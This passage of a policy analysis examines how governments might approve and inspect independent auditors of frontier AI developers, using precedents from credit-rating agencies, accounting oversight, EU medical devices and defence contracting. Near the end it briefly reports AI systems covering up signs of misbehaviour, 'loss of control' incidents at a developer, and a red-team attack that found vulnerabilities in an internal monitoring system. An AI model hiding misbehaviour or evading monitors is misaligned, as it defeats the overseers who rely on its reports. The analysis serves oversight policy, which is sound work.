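Kleiner and Soltas used these changes to infer who gained and who lost. Roughly, if workers leave an occupation when licensing arrives, the higher wage has not made up for the training. If customers spend less, the better quality was not worth the higher price to them. They estimated that licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Customers valued licensed work more, but the improvement offset only 80% of the price increase. When a new licence exempts people already in the job, only later entrants have to do the training,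 which would explain why established workers often support licensing.

These results apply to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers' willingness to pay rose more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend to occupations licensed everywhere, such as medicine, they estimated a rise of 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer. AI audits exist mostly to protect other people, so the 12% loss is weak evidence about them. The fall in supply is more likely to apply to AI audits too.

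Two other studies measured quality more directly. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to be licensed cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) examined American states that raised the university study required of certified accountants from 120 credit hours to 150. Fewer people entered the profession, including fewer strong candidates, and those who met the higher requirement did no better on the available measures of quality.

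The midwife laws set the first minimum standard for dangerous work, while the accounting rule added requirements to an existing minimum. An AI approval scheme would probably benefit more from a basic check on skill and security than from a long list of required degrees and years of experience.

### How credit-rating agencies got their approved list

Credit rating is a close precedent for AI auditing because the companies being assessed pay private assessors whom a government has approved. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies originally sold their grades to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Lawrence White's *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) suggests several reasons for the change, including the photocopier, which let investors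 share ratings without paying for them.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let securities firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It counted only the ratings of a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", to stop firms from buying good grades from a made-up agency. It treated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as recognised but never defined the term.

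The SEC's staff decided on other agencies case by case, mainly by asking whether the leading users of ratings already relied on them. A new agency therefore needed a national reputation to get the status, but would struggle to build that reputation without the status. According to White, the SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000.

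Other regulators began using the same list of credit rating agencies, so issuers needed a listed agency's rating whether or not investors trusted it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy described the agencies as selling "regulatory licences". The agencies lost little business when their work was poor. Moody's and S&P kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the securities backed by home loans that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

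### Separating the list from the payment

The payment model changed shortly before the list appeared, so economists can look for the effect of each separately. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's grades for the same bonds. S&P's grades were lower while it still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's, and the rise was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. There was no approved list yet, so having issuers pay seems to have inflated ratings without one.

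Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2018), in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, studied Moody's, which was already charging issuers when the SEC introduced its list of approved raters in 1975. Companies given a particular grade after the rule were more likely to default or be downgraded than companies given the same grade before it. The list therefore seems to have lowered standards without a change in the payment model. The mid-1970s recession complicates the comparison, and neither study measures how much the list or the payment model contributed to the mortgage failures 30 years later, which also involved new products and untested models.

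Adding competitors does not necessarily improve quality. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that when Fitch grew into a serious rival, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Fitch charged issuers too, so issuers had one more agency to choose from if they disliked a grade. But Xia's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, began to rate the same company.

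If AI developers pay every approved evaluator, admitting more evaluators may only make it easier for developers to find a lenient one. Approving a few evaluators funded by grants or public money could raise quality more than approving many that sell to developers.

### What the reforms of 2006 and 2010 changed

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC staff's informal letters with registration. The SEC must approve an applicant that meets the statutory conditions unless it finds, for example, that the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity. Large institutional investors must also certify that they use the applicant's ratings, which still favours agencies with established clients. The act also originally required three years in business, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed that condition.

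SEC staff had recognised two more agencies, DBRS and A.M. Best, before the 2006 act, bringing the list to five. It grew to ten under the new rules, and the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* records another registration in January 2026. But the three original firms still dominate, according to SEC (2025) figures.

| Measure | Combined share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All ratings outstanding, 2007 | 98.8% |
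| All ratings outstanding, end of 2023 | 94.15% |
| Ratings other than government bonds, end of 2023 | 78.6% |
| Ratings of asset-backed securities, end of 2023 | 67.24% |
| Ratings of insurance companies, end of 2023 | 58.61% |
| Revenue of all registered agencies, 2023 | 91.9% |

Newcomers have done best in specialised markets. A.M. Best has the most ratings of insurers, and DBRS rated 94% of new student-loan securities by value in the first half of 2024. Elsewhere, private lists of accepted agencies have partly replaced the government's. Many pension funds and bond managers have guidelines that require ratings from particular agencies, often naming the big three, and some bond indices have the same requirement. A government that approves more agencies therefore cannot assume that buyers will accept their ratings.

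Dodd-Frank required the SEC to inspect every registered credit rating agency each year and told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. In one early round of inspections, one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). In the 2024 round, inspectors were still pressing a small agency that had rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. But the law forbids the SEC to regulate ratings or the methods behind them, so inspectors can establish that an agency ignored its method but cannot object that the method is bad. SEC staff therefore warn that registration is not a "seal of approval".

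Demand for listed agencies' ratings also persists outside federal rules, because American insurers use them to work out how much capital they need. These include private ratings, which the public never sees. Private ratings accounted for 42% of the securities filings that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of them. Competition has finally reached the market, but in the part where outsiders are least able to check the grades. The Bank for International Settlements warned in October 2025 that some private ratings may be inflated.

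### A small agency's path through the rules

The rating agency Egan-Jones sought recognition for most of a decade before the SEC registered it in December 2007. The SEC later accused it of overstating its experience when it applied to rate asset-backed and government securities. In 2013 it became the first agency to lose its approved status for some kinds of rating, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. It could reapply after 18 months.

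Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt again in October 2025. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had adequate resources to produce ratings with integrity and promised a hearing and a decision by 12 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC refused the application in August. The refusal may have been right, but outsiders cannot easily tell, partly because the SEC relied on some non-public information.

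A sound rule on conflicts of interest can also favour large firms. A credit rating agency may not rate a client that brought in 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption after a client requested an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025, and the SEC (2026) refused in March. The SEC had earlier granted a temporary exemption to KBRA, another of the newer agencies.

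A 10% limit would be unworkable for AI evaluators today. A firm needs at least 11 clients to keep each one below 10% of its income, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Large accounting firms, with thousands of other clients, would comply easily. A rule for AI could instead cap the combined share of income from frontier developers, once public or pooled money exists to replace it. Until then, it could require evaluators to publish the share of income they get from each client.

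### What inspecting auditors did for audit quality

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. After Enron, Congress made every firm that audits a listed company register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. It learns most about a firm by reading its completed audit files, rather than by testing the firm before it registers.

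*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had worse records in reviews and inspections than those that stayed, and their clients' next auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. The reform mostly removed weak firms, as Leland's theory predicts.

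Foreign auditors provide a second test, because some governments, including China's, kept the board's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Both groups had to register, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection.

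The board's inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many of the audits they examine. The rate was 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It was lower for the Big Four accounting firms, at 20% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion when it signed, not that the client's accounts were wrong. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so these rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits and do not reliably show a trend.

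Firms have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. A body that inspects AI evaluators would face the same risk, especially if it tested them on models with planted faults, because an evaluator that learned where the faults were could pass without the skill to find them.

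The board's position is insecure. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new board chairman and three other new board members. An oversight board for AI auditors would have fewer clients, less money and probably weaker political support.

### New York City's audits without approved auditors

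New York City, by contrast, approves no auditors under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

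Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

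Enforcement added little. New York City's consumer and worker protection department received two complaints in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in New York's scheme. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. An approved list would have settled who could audit, but it would not have made employers admit that the law covered them or given auditors a right to the data. New York is therefore weak evidence for approving auditors and stronger evidence that an audit duty needs a clear scope and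 an active enforcer.

Illinois avoids one of these faults because its revenue and computing thresholds leave frontier developers less room to exempt themselves. Its auditors will also have a harder job than calculating ratios. A weak auditor could do more damage there, so Illinois has more reason than New York to check auditors' work.

### Who writes the criteria for AI auditors

California's SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). These groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts", according to the text in GovBuddy. The agency must also consult auditors, IVOs, academics, consumer groups, unions and others, as appropriate.

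Choosing engineers from rival companies stops any one developer from writing the rules, and those engineers know things about frontier models that officials do not. But all the rivals would prefer cheap audits and auditors who don't embarrass them. Established auditors prefer more expensive audits, since demanding criteria keep new competitors out. Both groups could still agree on criteria that a few familiar firms meet and outside critics do not, such as a minimum number of past engagements with frontier developers. Such a rule would look like a reasonable test of experience, but developers would control who passes it.

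An earlier version of SB 813 shows how a profession can gain a say in setting standards. It would have given the accountancy board a seat on a standards commission that the legislature later dropped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed giving that seat to a practising accountant who represented the profession and had experience of selling assurance on AI. By contrast, only two of the PCAOB's five members may be or have been certified accountants, and members may not practise while they serve.

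Accountants kept their partial exemption in AB 1405, California's law on registering auditors. A good argument for the exemption is that accountants already answer to a regulator with real powers, while most AI evaluators have no such regulator. The text in CalMatters also doesn't appear to exempt accountants from having to staff audits with people who have the right skills.

The state could remove the advantage this gives accountants over specialist evaluators by letting evaluators qualify for the same exemption if they follow a recognised code of their own. It should also publish the outcomes of complaints about both groups in one place, so buyers can compare the two.

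### Remedies and the evidence behind them

Inspecting finished work has the best evidence of raising audit quality. It appears to have improved audits even where entry requirements were the same, and it drove out weak firms more than strong ones. An inspector of AI auditors would need the power to declare a method inadequate, which the SEC lacks over rating agencies. The inspector would read the auditor's files, ask why the auditor chose some tests and skipped others, and repeat part of the work.

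Evidence from another field, teaching, also supports provisional entry. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?*, followed new teachers in New York City's public schools. Holding a standard certificate made little difference to pupils' results, and teachers' performance in their first two years predicted their later performance much better than certification did. A new AI evaluator could similarly get approval for a year or two and work as the second evaluator on real audits. The inspector should judge the new evaluator's work, since the lead evaluator would be judging a future competitor.

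Skill tests are promising, but their value depends on what they test. Angrist and Guryan (2008), in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, found that compulsory tests for American teachers raised teachers' pay without a matching rise in quality. Written exams for AI auditors could fail in the same way. Asking applicants to find planted faults in a model is much closer to the job, but nobody has shown that people who do well at it also do better audits. An approving body could check this by comparing applicants' scores with later inspection results, and it should drop any requirement that doesn't predict those results.

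Published criteria and deadlines seem to help new firms get in. The SEC's list of approved credit rating agencies grew from five to ten after the 2006 act set out open rules, and the SEC normally has 90 days to approve an application or start proceedings to refuse it. But the effect on market shares was modest, and there is little sign that publication alone improved ratings. In Britain, an issuer that hires two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10% of the market. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* shows which agencies qualify. An issuer can consider a small agency and still hire two large ones, so the rule may change little.

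Recertifying environmental auditors every two years in Gujarat did not stop them from reporting false readings. Renewal is worthwhile only if the approving body examines recent work. SB 813 sets no term for the status of an independent verification organization (IVO), but it requires the state to review its criteria regularly. The state could use each review to make existing IVOs requalify, so that the first firms approved have to meet the same criteria as newcomers.

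The argument for appeals rests on fairness, since there is little evidence that they affect quality. The SEC told Egan-Jones about its doubts months before deciding. Anthropic learned the Pentagon's formal reasons for excluding it only after the exclusion had begun. SB 813 calls for procedures to suspend or terminate an IVO but gives a rejected applicant no specific right of appeal. The state should add that right, with written reasons and a panel that includes no competing auditors. During an appeal, an existing auditor should normally keep working unless it has leaked secrets or falsified results.

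Conflict registers are inexpensive, but disclosing a conflict can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

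A register of interests is more useful when the interests people declare limit what they may decide. California could publish the employer, funding and AI shareholdings of everyone in its working groups, let the developers' engineers advise on technical questions, and leave the final vote on each criterion to people who neither sell audits nor have to buy them.

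## What happens when few firms are qualified

Every strict rule on conflicts of interest or experience disqualifies some of the few organisations able to examine a frontier developer. Barring people with a stake in AI companies from audits therefore does more harm than barring them from a final vote, where a working group loses little by excluding them.

### Who could do the work in late 2026

METR, the nonprofit with six staff inside Anthropic, probably has the widest experience. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 and reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's website lists about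 25 technical staff. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but the companies give it extensive free use of their models.

Vals AI has grown quickly by selling to the companies it tests. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), reports a $40 million investment at a $400 million valuation, and revenue eight times the total for 2025. The staff grew from eight to roughly 30 this year, according to CNBC. Model developers pay for the tests, an arrangement Krishnan compares to students paying to take a university entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. Vals mostly measures whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers and engineers. That helps customers choose a model, but it would not show a regulator whether a developer follows its own safety rules.

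| Organisation | Type | Size or funding | Recent frontier clients or hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Fewer than 50 staff; about $71 million pledged in six months | Anthropic, OpenAI | Loss of control, monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Six staff on its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI | Models that work against their developers |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Six-week pilot | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests |
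| SecureBio | Nonprofit | n/a | Anthropic, OpenAI | Biological risk |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic | Models and safeguards |
| Vals AI | Company | About 30 staff; $40 million raised in August | Several developers cite its scores | Professional skills, some cyber testing |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Government institutes also test models.

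None of the organisations in the table covers everything an audit might need. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for a review of the company's internal incentives, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Incidents also take up evaluators' time without warning. METR supplied most of the small team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to ITPro, California's attorney general described the break-in in a lawsuit filed in November as one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control.

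Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field's problem is money and the lack of a viable business model. The pledges to METR suggest that donors can solve this for a well-known organisation, at least for a few years. Hiring is slower because people who can do the work can also get jobs at the developers.

### Sixteen assessments and 36 assessors

Suppose eight developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes 120 staff-weeks. The total is 1,920 staff-weeks a year. If each assessor supplies 40 weeks a year, the work needs 48 assessors.

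The figure of 120 staff-weeks is invented but not unreasonably high. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a job for six people over four months, or about 100 staff-weeks. An audit of the whole company would have a wider scope.

Suppose a regulator has approved three firms with 12 assessors each. Together they supply 1,440 staff-weeks, enough to complete 12 of the 16 assessments. If a conflict of interest removes one firm, perhaps because a developer has bought a stake in it, the other two can complete only 8.

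Splitting the same 36 people into six firms of six would make the supply of assessments less fragile, because losing one firm would leave 30 assessors, enough for 10 assessments. But smaller firms would find it harder to keep a full range of specialists. Exclusivity would reduce capacity the most. If developers, to protect their secrets, insisted that a firm work for only one of them, three firms would complete 6 assessments and half their staff would have none to do.

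The shortage might lead to thinner assessments rather than missing reports. If the law penalised a developer for having no assessment, the three firms could cover all 16 by spending 90 staff-weeks on each instead of 120. With two firms, it would be 60. A regulator can easily count missing reports, but has to read the working files to notice thin ones.

Unfinished work also piles up. Suppose the three firms grow by 25% a year and every missed assessment still has to be done. They would be 4 assessments behind after the first year and 5 behind after the second, though by then they would nearly keep up with new work. They would clear the backlog in the fourth year.

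### Breast implants and Europe's lost notified bodies

Europe had a similar but longer experience with medical devices. From the 1990s, manufacturers of riskier devices needed a certificate from a notified body and could choose any such body in the EU. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

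French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then as many as 400,000 women worldwide may have had PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check a manufacturer's business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

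The weakness extended beyond PIP's auditors. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found notified bodies that were willing to help it onto the market.

The European Commission responded in 2013 with joint inspections, in which its experts and those of several member states examined each notified body together. It also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. Over the next five years the number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. Some of that decline was presumably intended, since a body that cannot pass a joint inspection should not certify devices such as heart valves.

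Problems began with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required every remaining notified body to apply again under stricter rules. It also required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and get new certificates for devices already on sale. So the EU cut the number of assessors and gave the rest more work. Authorities designated the first body in January 2019 and had designated only about 20 by May 2021, when the new rules took effect after a one-year delay caused by the pandemic.

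By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new rules and received about 2,000 certificates. Getting one commonly took 13 to 18 months. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Manufacturers began dropping products that sold in small numbers, and children's heart specialists warned that they were losing catheters used on newborns.

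In March 2023 the EU extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, as long as the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The number of notified bodies recovered to about 50 by 2025. A parallel law on laboratory tests raised the share of tests that need a notified body from under a tenth to about four-fifths, and the EU had to postpone that law's deadlines too.

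Some devices will therefore stay on sale until 11 years after the reform passed, under certificates from the system the reform was meant to replace. The mistake was in the timing, because manufacturers' deadlines kept running while the authorities were still deciding who could assess their devices. The delay doesn't show that stricter designation was itself a mistake. A law on AI audits could cause the same problem if it sets a deadline for developers and a demanding test for auditors.

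The shortage is easier to fix for frontier AI because the numbers are far smaller. The example above is short of 12 people, whereas Europe had to find enough people to reassess many thousands of devices.

### Defence contractors and their assessors

American defence contractors face a different kind of shortage. For years they declared their own compliance with 110 security requirements that protect sensitive unclassified information. Many must now pass an outside assessment every three years under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). An assessment firm must be authorised by an accreditation body and pass a government check of its own security, and it may not assess a company it helped to prepare.

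The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside certificate. In late 2025 there were fewer than 100 authorised assessment firms, and they had issued only hundreds of final certificates. Spread evenly over three years, the demand is about 25,500 assessments a year, or about five a week for each of 100 firms.

The Pentagon is phasing in the requirement. Contractors mostly assessed themselves in the first year, from November 2025. The phase that calls for outside certificates was scheduled to begin on 10 November 2026, and the last phase follows in 2028. A contractor that meets at least 80% of the requirements can also get a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix most kinds of gap. These measures spread out the demand for assessments, but they may not spread it enough, because a contractor that waits until a tender requires the certificate will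 probably not get it in time.

The shortage hurts small contractors most, because they lose the contract if they cannot get a certificate in time, while large ones can book assessments years ahead and pay more. The rule against assessing one's own consulting clients is sensible, but it also reduces capacity, since many assessment firms sell preparation too and cannot assess the companies they prepare. AI evaluators that help developers design safeguards will face the same limit.

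CMMC assessors check contractors against a published list of requirements, which a training course can teach in weeks. Nobody has written an equivalent list for frontier models, so a government could not expand the supply of AI assessors just by offering more courses.

### Four accounting firms and the fear of having three

When only a few firms are qualified, punishing one can leave many clients without an auditor, as happened in accounting. Until 2002 five firms audited nearly all large American companies. In June that year a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into Enron, and the firm gave up its licences to audit public companies. More than 2,000 listed clients had to find another auditor. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

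In August 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors could have indicted the firm but agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. The decision was defensible, since an indictment might have left only three large accounting firms, but it also showed all four that prosecutors would hesitate to destroy one of them.

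In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that 82% of large companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. A company looking for a new auditor often cannot consider all four of the largest accounting firms, because one is its current auditor and another may do consulting work for it that would create a conflict. GAO did not find that concentration had significantly raised fees, so a shortage of firms does not always raise prices as much as theory suggests.

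Regulators elsewhere have been tougher. In 2006 Japan suspended most of the audit work of ChuoAoyama, a large firm affiliated with PwC, for two months. Clients left, and the firm closed the following year. Germany took a middle course in 2023, when its audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of the failed payments company Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones. EY kept its existing clients, so the ban left no company suddenly without an auditor.

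The German penalty is the better model for AI. The FRONTIER Act would compel officials to revoke an independent verification organisation's (IVO's) licence after certain findings. In the example, revoking one of three licences would leave another four assessments undone, so officials would have a strong reason not to make the finding. They would use smaller penalties more often, such as suspending the lead assessor, barring the firm from new clients or making it pay another firm to repeat the work.

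### Prices, rivals and second opinions

At the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, a developer that went 90 days without a required assessor could owe $90 million, far more than an assessment would cost. Developers without an assessor would therefore have a strong incentive to outbid one another. For the first year or two, the higher fees would mostly affect which developers got assessors, because training new ones takes time. Some of the extra money might go to higher salaries, which would help evaluators keep staff who would otherwise join a developer.

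A shortage of evaluators can also make them more independent. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Public pressure after the summer's incidents may explain much of that change, but Anthropic also had few alternatives to METR, which must have helped. METR was also free to walk away, because donors pay for its work.

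When few firms qualify, rivals share an assessor. An evaluator that has seen inside several developers can tell which has unusually weak monitoring. Sharing an assessor also puts several companies' secrets in one place. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Anthropic's restrictions on METR's embedded team guard against leaks, but they also leave fewer people free to move to where they are most needed.

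When few testers are approved, their shared blind spots also matter more. Assigning a second team to every assessment would help, but in the example it would double the number of assessors needed from 48 to 96.

### Waiting until assessors exist

The FRONTIER Act is designed to avoid Europe's mistake. A very large developer would not have to hire an IVO until one year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later.

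The clause is a good idea, but its trigger is weak because a single licence would start the duty for every developer. If that first IVO had 12 assessors, it could do two assessments a year for each of two developers, and the others would have a duty they could not meet. The bill also sets no deadline for granting a licence, so an official who disliked the scheme could delay the duty indefinitely by approving nobody. It would be better to start the duty for each developer when an IVO without a conflict of interest was available to assess it, and to set a date after which a public body would do the assessment instead. The EU's code of practice excuses a developer that looks for an evaluator and finds none, but this leaves the model without an outside test.

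The bill would also have GAO report to Congress every year on the state of the IVO market and the firms' independence from the industry, and recommend ways to preserve that independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Similar figures from Europe's surveys of notified bodies gave legislators early warning of the 2024 cliff. GAO should count assessors as well as firms, and publish how long developers wait and how many staff-weeks each assessment gets. A yearly report will still be slow for a field in which METR raised five times its 2024 contributions in six months.

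### Adding people to the pool

In the example, anything that takes 30 staff-weeks off each assessment would end the shortage, since the approved firms can supply 90 staff-weeks for each of the 16 assessments. Subcontracting, which the FRONTIER Act allows, could do this, but only if the subcontractors are new to the field. If all three IVOs hire the same few people from SecureBio, the shortage moves to the subcontractors.

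The same goes for temporary approval. A fourth firm of 12, approved for a year or two under supervision, would bring the total to exactly 48, but only if it didn't recruit from the other three. Temporary approvals also tend to last. Europe's old device certificates were a stopgap, and legislators extended them under pressure from everyone who depended on them. An approval would be harder to extend for convenience if it ended unless an inspector had read the firm's work.

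Training is cheap at this scale. If a new assessor costs $300,000 a year and needs two years to become useful (both figures are invented), training 12 would cost $7.2 million. That is about a tenth of what METR raised, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend far more on evaluation capacity. But a trainee funded by Anthropic is not much help to a regulator that wants an independent assessment of Anthropic. Public or pooled money would be more useful, perhaps on condition that trainees spend a few years with an evaluator before joining a developer.

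Mutual recognition could cut the demand for assessments instead. If the two yearly assessments exist only because two governments each require one, the governments could halve the total to 8 by accepting each other's, and even two firms could complete that many. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a similar arrangement in 2025, under which developers would test once and could share the results with a network of government institutes. However, the most lenient government could then set the standard for all. PIP needed approval from only one notified body to sell its implants throughout the EU. Governments should recognise reports only from assessors whose files they may inspect, and keep the power to ask for a second assessment.

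### Public evaluators, AI agents and smaller jobs

Governments could also employ assessors directly. Scale AI, which had an interest in the question because it had just won the work, argued that in-house government testing would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. It has a point about volume, but a public team need not do every assessment. Twelve public assessors could take the four assessments that private firms had no time for, or replace a firm with a conflict of interest. They would not depend on a developer to hire them again. The difficulties would be their pay and the political control that already worries critics of federal licensing.

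Using AI agents in audits could save the most time. An agent can read far more transcripts than a person, and reading logs, repeating a developer's tests and checking records against policies make up much of an assessment. If agents saved a quarter of the 120 staff-weeks each assessment takes, three firms could complete all 16 assessments.

It is less clear how far evaluators can trust the agents. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in doubted the agents' judgement. The strongest agents come from the companies under audit, so an evaluator might use Claude to look for faults in Claude, and both could miss the same things. Using an OpenAI model instead would give Anthropic's records to a competitor. An evaluator can run an open model on its own computers, but such models are some months behind the best. The evidence may also be unreliable, since METR warned in October that AI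 systems had begun to cover up signs of misbehaviour. Evaluators could test agents on planted faults before relying on them.

A regulator that is still short of assessors could ask for some smaller assessments. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent about six staff-weeks over three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. With 1,440 staff-weeks, the three firms could give each of the eight developers one full assessment a year and use the remaining 480 to give each a targeted check of 60 staff-weeks, on a subject the regulator could choose.
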